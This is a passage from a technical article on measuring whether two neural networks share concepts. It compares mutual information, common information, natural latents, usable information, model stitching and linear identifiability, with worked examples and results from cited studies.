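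The same problem arose in research on probes, which are classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed using a probe to estimate I(Z_A;C), which would mean always preferring the most accurate probe, however complex. They then proved that I(Z_A;C) must equal the information that the sentence itself contains about the property. Their proof concerns BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context, and assumes that no two of these vectors are the same. (Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar property for decoder-only models.) A perfect probe would therefore measure something about language rather than about BERT.

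Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that imperfect probes can wrongly rank representations by how much information they contain. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on parts of speech in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. But BERT's estimated information was 0.13 bits lower than fastText's in Turkish, and it was higher in only five of the eleven languages. The true information can't be lower for BERT, because its vector for a word determines which word it is, and that determines the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute BERT's lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

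They concluded that it makes no sense to look for more syntax in the activations than in the sentence, and that future work should study how easy information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the mathematics but thought the mistake was making mutual information the goal of probing. Their example is a map that gives every distinct sentence its own integer. The integer has as much information about any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, yet BERT's activations are far more useful. Their diagnosis seems better for comparing networks, because networks clearly differ in what their activations make easy to predict. Measuring that difference requires restricting the decoder.

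### The conditional criterion

Raw mutual information rewards a network for keeping everything, which is why the pixels always score at least as high as a trained layer. Almudévar and Ortega give a definition of equal information that avoids this. They count two representations as similar when

I(X;Z_B|Z_A) = I(X;Z_A|Z_B) = 0.

The first term is the information B's activations add about the input once A's are known, and the second is the reverse. For deterministic networks with discrete inputs, I(X;Z_B|Z_A) equals H(Z_B|Z_A), so both terms are zero exactly when each network's activations determine the other's. This means that two inputs produce the same activations in A if and only if they do in B.

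This is an improvement for networks that discard a lot of information. Suppose network B keeps only the shape and size of the objects in the earlier three-bit example. The raw picture has the maximum mutual information with B, but it fails the criterion because it also contains the colour, which is 1 bit that B lacks.

If network A is injective, it maps different inputs to different activations, so its activations determine the input and B's can add no information about it. A therefore always passes the test, as do the raw pixels. A network that loses only a little information about the input comes close to passing, whatever B has learned, because I(X;Z_B|Z_A) is at most H(X|Z_A), the uncertainty about the input that remains once A's activations are known.

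Almudévar and Ortega also define similarity for a particular task Y by replacing X with Y. Injective networks pass this version of the test too, for every task. Almudévar and Ortega expect real layers to fail in one direction, because a non-invertible layer loses information that no map can restore. Such a layer does lose information over all possible vectors, but on a dataset the loss is often tiny or absent.

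Almudévar and Ortega start from these definitions but note that the quantities are hard to estimate, that the task version assumes maps of unlimited complexity between the networks, and that the input version ignores geometry. The last two objections are close to the problem described here, and restricting the family of decoders, as they do, addresses it directly.

### From an amount to a variable

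Even if the value of mutual information did vary between networks, it still wouldn't identify what two networks share, because it is only an amount. In the coloured-shapes example, 1 bit could mean a shared shape or a shared colour.

Gács and Körner (1973), in *Common information is far less than mutual information*, studied a quantity that does come with a variable. Their common information is

C_GK(Z_A;Z_B) = max H(a(Z_A)),

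where the maximum runs over all functions a and b such that a(Z_A) = b(Z_B) with probability 1. The variable that attains it is the most detailed one that someone could compute from either network's activations alone.

We can find the common variable by drawing a table with a row for each activation of A and a column for each activation of B, and marking the pairs that occur. We then link any two marked cells in the same row or column. The linked cells form separate blocks, and the common variable is the label of the block, as *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) explains. If A stores the colour and shape of the objects in the three-bit example and B stores their shape and size, the table has one block for circles and one for squares, so the common variable is the shape, up to a relabelling of its values.

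Common information never exceeds mutual information. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) shows that common information is zero if the table forms a single block, and that it equals mutual information only if the two variables are independent within each block. The shape example meets the second condition, because colour and size are independent once the shape is known.

Identifying the common variable helps with some of the earlier failures. Two networks with unrelated main features and a faint common nuisance, such as brightness, had infinite mutual information. Their common variable is the brightness, which a researcher could recognize and dismiss. Another pair had infinite mutual information although no single property could be computed from each network separately. Their common variable is a constant, so their common information is zero.

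For injective networks, however, every row and every column of the table has exactly one marked cell. Each input forms its own block, so the common variable is the whole input, even when both networks are untrained.

The problem remains even if we first strip each network's activations of whatever is irrelevant to the other's. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that such a reduction leaves common information unchanged, as long as it keeps everything in one variable that helps predict the other. With injective networks, the reduction removes nothing, because every detail of A's activations helps to predict B's exactly.

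### What a little noise does to common information

Suppose half the pictures show a dog, and each network represents whether there is a dog as a single bit, which it independently flips on one picture in a thousand. The mutual information between the networks is 0.98 bits. But all four combinations of bits occur, so the table has one block and the common information is zero.

Continuous noise has the same effect. If independent normal noise affects every unit, any activation of A can occur together with any activation of B. If a(Z_A) = b(Z_B) holds with probability 1, it would then also hold for independently drawn activations. Two independent variables can always be equal only if both are constant, so the activations of A and B have only constant functions in common.

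Gács and Körner originally asked how many identical random bits per pair two people could produce from a long sequence of pairs if each saw only one side. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) describes the quantity in these terms. By the theorem, the two people's rate is zero whenever the table has a single block, even if they use long sequences and a clever code to try to average out the noise.

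Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, approached the problem from the other side. He looked for a variable W that explains the whole relationship between two variables, in the sense that they are independent once W is known, and that does so with as little information as possible:

C_W(Z_A;Z_B) = min I(W;Z_A,Z_B), over all W with I(Z_A;Z_B|W) = 0.

In Wyner's common information, W need not be computable from either variable. The two dog detectors from earlier, which agree on 80% of inputs, have 0.28 bits of mutual information and no Gács–Körner common information. Their Wyner common information is 0.71 bits, by a formula in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019). For these detectors, W can be a hidden yes/no variable that each one independently gets wrong on about 11% of inputs.

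The same paper's formula for normal variables applies to the earlier example of two neurons that carry one signal S with independent noise β. All values are in nats.

| Noise β | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.96 | 2.65 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 4.26 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 6.56 | 7.25 |
| none | infinite | infinite | infinite |

For any positive β, the signal S attains Wyner's minimum, so his definition identifies the right variable, while Gács and Körner's identifies none. Wyner's quantity also changes smoothly with the distribution when the variables take finitely many values, while the Gács–Körner value can jump. But Wyner's quantity still depends on the noise. It is infinite without noise, and *Common Information Dimension* (2023) notes that it is also infinite for any pair of normal vectors with an exact linear relation between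 them.

The general argument also applies to Wyner's version. If both networks are injective, their activations become independent given W only when W determines the input. Then W again contains all the information in the input, so the minimum is H(X).

Mutual information lies between the two quantities, and in general no variable corresponds to it. In *On common information*, Muchnik (1998) studied individual strings instead of random variables and showed that many pairs have common information that "can not be materialized", meaning that no third string contains it. In a 1974 manuscript, Ahlswede and Körner gave mutual information a meaning in terms of messages, but the number of "shared" bits depends on how one divides up the messages. Three encoders, one receiving U, one V and one both, send messages to a decoder that must reconstruct U and V. If the first and third messages together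 are limited to H(U) bits, and the second and third together to H(V) bits, the third message can be as long as I(U;V). But if only the total length matters, the first two encoders can send everything in H(U,V) bits and the third can send nothing.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when agents with different internal concepts can be sure of translating between them. (Wentworth also set the SERI MATS teams their problem about representations.) Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, O₁ and O₂, but may use different hidden variables, called latents, to explain how the parts are related.

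A latent Λ over two parts, O₁ and O₂, is natural if it meets two conditions. Under *mediation*, O₁ and O₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for all the dependence between them. Under *redundancy*, each part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|O₁) = H(Λ|O₂) = 0. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable region of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of molecules in one region barely help predict those in a distant one. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the two regions.

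Their central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, so that Λ′ = a(O₁) = b(O₂) for some functions a and b. Given Λ, a(O₁) and b(O₂) are independent but always equal, so they must be constant. Λ therefore determines Λ′.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of any latents of Bob's that satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might use O₁ or O₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of O₁ and also a function of O₂. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so a natural latent is unique up to recoding.

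The results also hold approximately. In one example, a coin has an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

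If Λ is a natural latent, redundancy means that its entropy H(Λ) can't exceed the Gács–Körner common information, and mediation means that it can't be less than Wyner's. Mutual information is at least the Gács–Körner value and at most Wyner's, so all three quantities must equal H(Λ). An exact natural latent therefore exists only in the special case that Csirmaz describes, where the parts are independent within each block. Wentworth and Lorell reach the same condition in different terms, and say that the interesting cases are usually approximate.

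If we put Z_A and Z_B in place of O₁ and O₂, and both networks are injective, their natural latent is the whole input. Each network's activations determine the input, and once it is known, both sets of activations are fixed and therefore independent. If every unit in the three-bit example has independent noise of 0.1, the Gács–Körner common information, which allows no error, drops to zero. But the picture remains an excellent approximate natural latent, because either network's activations still leave less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about it.

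The theory concerns latents over parts of the world, so this is not an objection to it. Two regions of a gas, or two photographs of the same dog, each have details of their own, which the latent has to leave out. Two networks given the same picture have no such details.

A fairer application would take O₁ and O₂ from the inputs and use the natural latent over them, if there is one, as the concept C to look for in each network. The choice of C would then be principled rather than arbitrary, and it would exclude the list of coin flips, which can't be recovered from a second photograph of the same dog. Wentworth and Lorell also give an intuitive argument, though not a theorem, for expecting networks to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that must predict one part from another through a narrow channel should tend to use it.

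An injective network's activations already determine every property of the input, natural or not, so the translation guarantee adds nothing for such a network. The guarantee is only that some function from the activations to C exists, and neither mediation nor redundancy limits how hard that function is to compute.

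## Limiting the decoder: usable information and stitching

A test of shared concepts has to account for how hard each property is to compute from a network's activations. One way is to allow only certain decoders, such as linear ones, and measure how well the best of them predicts the property.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this idea a precise form. They start with a predictive family V, the set of decoders that a comparison allows. Each decoder f takes an activation vector z and returns a probability distribution over the values of some target Y. A decoder can also receive a blank input, written ∅, in which case it has to predict Y without any evidence. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family can achieve from the activations,

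H_V(Y|Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](y),

and let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest loss from the blank input. Usable information is the reduction in loss:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z).

(Decoders may approach the minimum without reaching it.) Every family must also let a decoder ignore the activations, so usable information is never negative.

If the family contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. A common choice is to allow only linear regression with Gaussian error of fixed variance. With a suitable value for that variance, usable information in nats equals the variance in Y that the regression explains, which is R² times the total variance of Y.

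With a restricted decoder family, processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A program that analyses ordinary language can predict almost nothing from it, but a good deal once it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not violate the data processing inequality, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. A trained layer can therefore score higher than the raw pixels, which is impossible with mutual information.

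Usable information also depends on direction. Suppose network A has two units that store colour c and shape s as independent fair bits, and network B has the same two units plus a third that stores c⊕s. The mutual information is 2 bits in either direction. Linear regression predicts A's units perfectly from B's, so R² is 1. It predicts only two of B's three units from A's, because c⊕s is uncorrelated with both c and s, so R² is 2/3. B has already computed c⊕s, which A's next layers would still have to compute.

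Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if every log-probability assigned by decoders in the family lies between −B and B, an estimate from N samples is probably close to the true value. One term in their error bound reflects the family's capacity to fit chance patterns and typically shrinks like 1/√N. The other reflects ordinary sampling error, and is about 0.03 nats at 98% confidence with B = 5 nats and a million samples. This is compatible with McAllester and Stratos's theorem because usable information depends only on decoders in the family.

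### Colour in the three-bit example

In the earlier example with three coin flips, network A stores colour, shape and size plainly, while network B scrambles them. Suppose the target is colour and the family is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum t of the units plus a constant and converts it into a probability of "blue". With a blank input, the best prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 1 bit.

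The decoder can read colour from A by putting a weight w on the colour unit and using t = w(c − ½). The loss approaches zero as w grows, so A has 1 bit of usable information about colour.

B gives the decoder no usable information about colour. Let y be 1 for blue and −1 for red, so that the loss on one picture is log₂(1 + e^(−yt)). Because this function is convex in yt, its average is at least its value at the average of yt. Colour is independent of each individual unit in B, so yt averages zero whatever the weights, and the average loss is at least log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The decoder can already achieve a loss of 1 bit with a blank input.

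A linear classifier on B's units can still be right about colour on 75% of pictures. It answers "blue" unless b2 and b3 are both 0, and it is wrong when both are 1. A weighted sum that is high when either unit is on is even higher when both are, so logistic regression would be most confident where it is wrong. A different family could use the linear classifier's answer and assign a separate probability to each of the two answers. "Red" would then always be right and "blue" would be right two times in three, which gives 0.31 bits of usable information about colour.

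| Decoders allowed | Colour from A (bits) | Colour from B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0 |
| Linear threshold, with a probability for each answer | 1 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression with products of units | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the decoder can use the product of b2 and b3, and the difference between the networks disappears. So the value for B ranges from 0 to 1 bit depending on the decoder family, even with only eight pictures. But each value measures how much information a specific family can extract from B, and the first row shows a difference in encoding that doesn't affect mutual information.

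### Stitching one network to another

Stitching uses network B's own later layers, h_B, as the decoder instead of a new one. Both networks are frozen, and a trained map s converts A's activations into inputs for h_B. The usual score compares the stitched network's accuracy with B's own. This test comes close to the working definition of a shared concept, which requires that later layers can use the representation.

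Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a version of model stitching in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) kept the connecting maps weak so that they would align the two networks without doing much of the task themselves. Image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched together at every layer with little loss of accuracy, and so could networks of the same design trained on ImageNet with and without labels.

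Almudévar and Ortega connect stitching with usable information. Suppose the family contains h_B, which reads B's activations, and every combination of h_B with an allowed map s, which reads A's. They prove that for a task Y,

I_V(Z_B→Y|Z_A) = max(0, best stitched loss − B's own loss).

The left-hand side is conditional usable information, the reduction in loss when a decoder that already has A's activations also gets B's. If stitching does not increase the loss, adding B's activations to A's does not improve predictions for this family of decoders.

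The formula is correct, but the word "conditional" overstates what this family can measure, because none of its decoders takes activations from both networks as input. Suppose the task is a balanced yes/no label, and each network represents it correctly on 90% of inputs, with independent errors. Either network alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so a stitch from A into B does not increase the loss, and the formula gives zero. But both sets of activations together leave only 0.26 bits, so B adds 0.21 bits. This is also a counterexample to their claim that, with unrestricted maps and an optimal h_B, perfect stitching means that B has no further information about the task. Their proof shows that A leaves no more uncertainty about the label than B does, but two networks can leave equal uncertainty and still carry different information about it.

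The stitching loss is better understood as a one-way performance gap, since it can be small in one direction and large in the other. If network A distinguishes a hundred breeds of dog and network B only distinguishes dogs from cats, B's later layers can work well with A's activations, but A's later layers can't work well with B's. Almudévar and Ortega therefore train a map in each direction, divide each stitched accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy, and report the lower ratio.

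They propose a second score, which does not depend on a task. It is the R² of the best allowed map from A's activations to B's, or from B's to A's, whichever is lower. They derive it from conditional usable information about the input by dropping a term for the uncertainty about B's activations given the input. That term is zero for unlimited decoders but usually not for linear ones, because a linear decoder usually can't reproduce a deep layer from pixels. Xu and colleagues' result on linear regression justifies the score more simply, since each R² is the usable information from one network's activations about the other's, divided by the variance of the activations being predicted.

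With this score, a larger family of maps cannot lower the similarity, because every map in the smaller family is still available and the best prediction error cannot increase. Almudévar and Ortega prove this for both directions and conclude that two representations that look different under rigid maps may look identical under flexible ones.

### Testing the scores on image networks

Almudévar and Ortega trained or collected 58 image models with 14 architectures, on datasets ranging from MNIST digits to ImageNet photographs. They compared layers between models trained on the same dataset, for a total of 12,459 pairs of layers. They connected the layers with linear maps, which in convolutional networks were applied at each position in the image. They used three nested families of maps: approximate rotations, rotations with a single overall scaling, and unconstrained affine maps (a linear map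 plus a constant).

Many pairs of layers stitched about equally well in both directions, but a substantial number stitched much better in one. For every pair, the R² score was higher with scaled rotations than with rotations, and higher still with affine maps, as theory requires.

They also tested how the task affects stitching, using CIFAR-100, which sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader groups. They left the networks unchanged and trained only new output layers for the broader groups. Similarity on the 20 groups was almost always at least as high as on the 100 classes. Two networks can therefore share the information needed to recognise a vehicle without sharing the information needed to tell a bus from a tram.

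For fully connected networks, they then compared three standard similarity scores with their own R² score for scaled rotations:

- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares dot products between the activations for each pair of inputs. Its agreement with their score, also expressed as an R², was 0.937.
- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** tabulates distances between inputs and compares their rank order. Its agreement was 0.912.
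- **Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA)** keeps the main directions of variation in each layer and measures how strongly the best-matched directions correlate. Its agreement was 0.650.

So CKA and RSA mostly rank layers in the same order as scaled rotations do, and using either in effect restricts the family of decoders. SVCCA agrees less with that ranking, possibly because it discards the directions with the least variance. The standard scores are still not exact measures of usable information, and Almudévar and Ortega call them empirical proxies. Some agreement would occur anyway, because neighbouring layers are similar by almost any measure.

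All the networks were vision models trained with labels, and none was a transformer. No comparison paired a fully connected network with a convolutional one. Two language models with different designs, or a language model and a vision model, might behave differently, and these comparisons matter most for claims that all networks converge on the same concepts.

A high R² in both directions was good evidence that stitching would work. As R² approached 1, nearly all pairs kept more than 95% of the receiving network's accuracy. But many pairs with low R² also stitched well, because stitching only has to preserve the information the task needs, while R² depends on all the variation in the activations.

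### Successful stitches between unrelated networks

Because stitching requires so little, it can succeed for the wrong reasons. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could reach high accuracy with a late layer of one network stitched into a much earlier layer of another. They suspected that the connecting maps were finding activations that differed from those the receiving layers normally get but led to similar answers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched image classifiers to networks trained on different tasks and different kinds of data, and even to random noise arranged in clusters.

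Noise could pass a stitching test if it clusters by class. Suppose A's activations form ten tight clusters, one for each class, with their centres in general position. An affine map can then send the ten centres to any ten points, including activations that B's later layers classify correctly. The stitched network will be nearly perfect, although the map uses only ten of B's activations and A need not represent anything about the pictures beyond their class. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) argues more generally that a map can succeed by producing only a small set of activations sufficient for each behaviour, so its success does not mean that both networks do the task in the same way.

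Training the map to reproduce B's activations, instead of B's answers, makes the test stricter. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls the two approaches direct matching and task loss matching. In the example with noise, direct matching could recover only the average activation for each class, not the variation within classes. R² would therefore be low in most middle layers, but possibly not in a final layer, where B's own activations may have collapsed into ten clusters.

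Another option is to change the inputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the misleading results arise because ordinary stitching doesn't account for which changes to an input each network ignores. If A recognises cats by shape and B by fur, their activations will sort ordinary pictures into the same classes, but only A would recognise a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat.

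### When the family is too large

Enlarging the family of decoders can only raise the R² score, so a large enough family fails in the same way as raw mutual information. If any decoder is allowed, two injective networks predict each other perfectly, whether or not they have been trained.

Even linear decoders can be too flexible on a finite dataset. The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues showed that scores unaffected by invertible linear maps become uninformative once layers have as many neurons as there are inputs. Linear regression fails at the same width. If the activations form a table Z with n linearly independent rows, one for each input, and p ≥ n columns, then the equation ZM = T has a solution M for any table of targets T with n rows. Linear regression then has an R² of 1 whether the targets are the other network's activations, the meaningless coin flips used earlier, or anything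 else.

Regression can also fit by chance when a layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs. If p neurons are unrelated to the target, regression on n inputs still explains about p/n of the target's variance. With 2,048 neurons and 10,000 pictures, R² would be about 0.2 even if the target were a series of random coin flips. Fitting the map on some inputs and scoring it on others removes this chance fit from the score, as long as there are many more inputs than neurons. Otherwise, the researcher has to limit the family of allowed maps further, for example by penalising large weights.

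Kornblith and colleagues' deeper objection to ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the size of a direction in activation space matters. Networks trained from different random starting weights have similar large directions of variation, and training usually makes faster progress along large directions than small ones. The earlier example with a faint common nuisance, f = (x1, δx3) and g = (x2, δx3), shows the problem with ignoring size. Canonical correlation analysis, which ignores all invertible linear maps, finds one matched pair of directions with correlation 1 and one with correlation 0, so the average is 0.5 however faint the nuisance is.

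At δ = 0.01, R² is about 0.0001, because R² weights each direction in the target by its variance. For the two nearly identical networks x1 and x1 + 0.01x2, R² is 0.9999. Unlike mutual information, linear regression ranks these pairs correctly without added noise.

### Is the choice of family arbitrary?

The choice of decoder family is open to the same objection as the choice of noise level, namely that it is arbitrary. A researcher can make two networks look similar by allowing more flexible maps, or different by allowing only rotations. Almudévar and Ortega accept that there is no universal score and regard this freedom to choose as useful, but it is useful only if there are reasons to prefer one family to another.

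The structure of the networks is one reason linear decoders are a natural choice for testing what information is immediately available. Each neuron in a standard next layer computes a weighted sum and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, so a single neuron there could pick out any property that logistic regression can read. The next layer's weights can also absorb any invertible linear map, as noted earlier. A nonlinear decoder with as many layers as remain would be a fairer test of what the rest of the network could use, and it might find colour in both A and B. The network's structure therefore narrows the choice to a few decoder families but doesn't settle it. This argument also concerns only what later layers could read, and a linear decoder may find a property that they never use.

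A mathematical argument supports linear maps more directly, though only for the last layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider networks that assign each label y a probability proportional to

e^(f(x)·g(y)),

where f(x) is the final activation vector for input x, and g(y) is a learned vector for the label. This form includes language models such as GPT-2, where the labels are next tokens. The log of the ratio between two labels' probabilities is

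f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose a second network, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same dimension, gives exactly the same probabilities. Choose as many labels y as the vectors have dimensions, and put the differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the second network. All the log ratios agree, so Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. If L is invertible, then

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x).

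The final activations of one network are therefore a linear function of the other's, and the map is invertible under a similar condition on the inputs. Researchers call this result identifiability up to linear maps. It requires more labels than dimensions, which is plausible for a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but false for a ten-class classifier with hundreds of final neurons. It also requires the two networks to output exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained networks never do.

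When the probabilities are only nearly equal, the conclusion can fail completely. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of networks that always agree on the most likely label but arrange the other labels differently around it. They then lengthened the label vectors, which made both networks more confident. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the activations stayed near 0.001, whereas a linear relation would give 1. The divergence became small because the networks differed only on the other labels, and it gives almost no weight to labels with tiny probabilities.

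They saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the final layer. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while another placed them between automobiles and horses. The networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and their average canonical correlation was 0.55. However, their outputs also differed substantially, with a divergence of about 1.1. Two neurons also leave little room to separate ten classes. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

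A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that the conclusion does hold approximately when output similarity is measured by the distance between logits, the scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. If two networks' logits are close enough, their final activations are nearly linear functions of each other, and any concept that a linear decoder can read from one is approximately readable from the other. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence also guarantees close logits if no label's probability is ever too small, but the guarantee is very weak. With 50,000 labels, the bound multiplies the divergence by more than 20 million even in the best case.

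The same paper tested the effect on concepts. A teacher network learned to recognise 33 kinds of bird and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. Student networks then learned to imitate the teacher's outputs for the kinds of bird. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities recognised the birds well, but linear decoders could recover the attributes from their activations only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. The best students that matched its logits came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on the attributes, though they were somewhat worse at recognising the birds.

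These findings are a strong reason not to infer shared concepts from similar behaviour, but they don't count against linear decoders. In the bird experiment, a linear decoder detected a large difference that comparing the predicted birds would have missed. Identifiability gives linear maps a special status in the final layer, for networks whose logits are close. No comparable theorem covers the middle layers, where researchers most often look for concepts, so the case for linear maps there rests on what information the next layer can use.

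Averaging over all linear decoders avoids choosing a single target. *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* (Schütt, 2024) draws random weights for a linear decoder and measures how well someone could tell from its outputs which network's activations it was reading. The resulting measure is symmetric and, like CKA, depends only on dot products between the activations for pairs of inputs. But it compares whole representations, so a high similarity wouldn't show whether the networks share the concept of a dog.

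### What a test of shared concepts has to state

The first requirement is a named concept C and a set of inputs. The inputs have to vary the concept separately from whatever usually accompanies it, for example dogs separately from leashes. The concept should also recur in inputs the decoder has not seen, which rules out arbitrary lists such as the coin flips.

Researchers also have to state which family of decoders they used and why they chose it. Reporting results for several nested families is better than reporting them for one. "Colour can be decoded from A but not from B with logistic regression, and adding products of units removes the difference" is much more informative than a similarity of 0.5. Researchers should fit every decoder on one set of inputs and score it on another. They should also report the number of inputs and any penalty on the weights, since both affect what the family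 can fit.

If C is readable from both networks, a researcher can test whether they encode it compatibly. The researcher trains a decoder for C on network B, fits a map from A's activations to B's without using labels for C, and applies the decoder to the mapped activations. Leaving out the labels prevents the map from learning C itself. The procedure must also work with the networks exchanged, because success in one direction may only mean that one network contains everything in the other.

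Finally, the scores need baselines from the raw inputs and from untrained networks. A linear classifier can identify most MNIST digits from raw pixels, so a similar score from a trained layer would be no evidence that the network had learned anything about digits. An untrained layer can also make a property readable by chance. Adding a wide ReLU layer with random weights and biases on top of network B's three units almost surely gives the eight pictures linearly independent activation vectors. Logistic regression can then read colour perfectly from the untrained layer, which gives 1 bit of usable information about colour, the same as network A.
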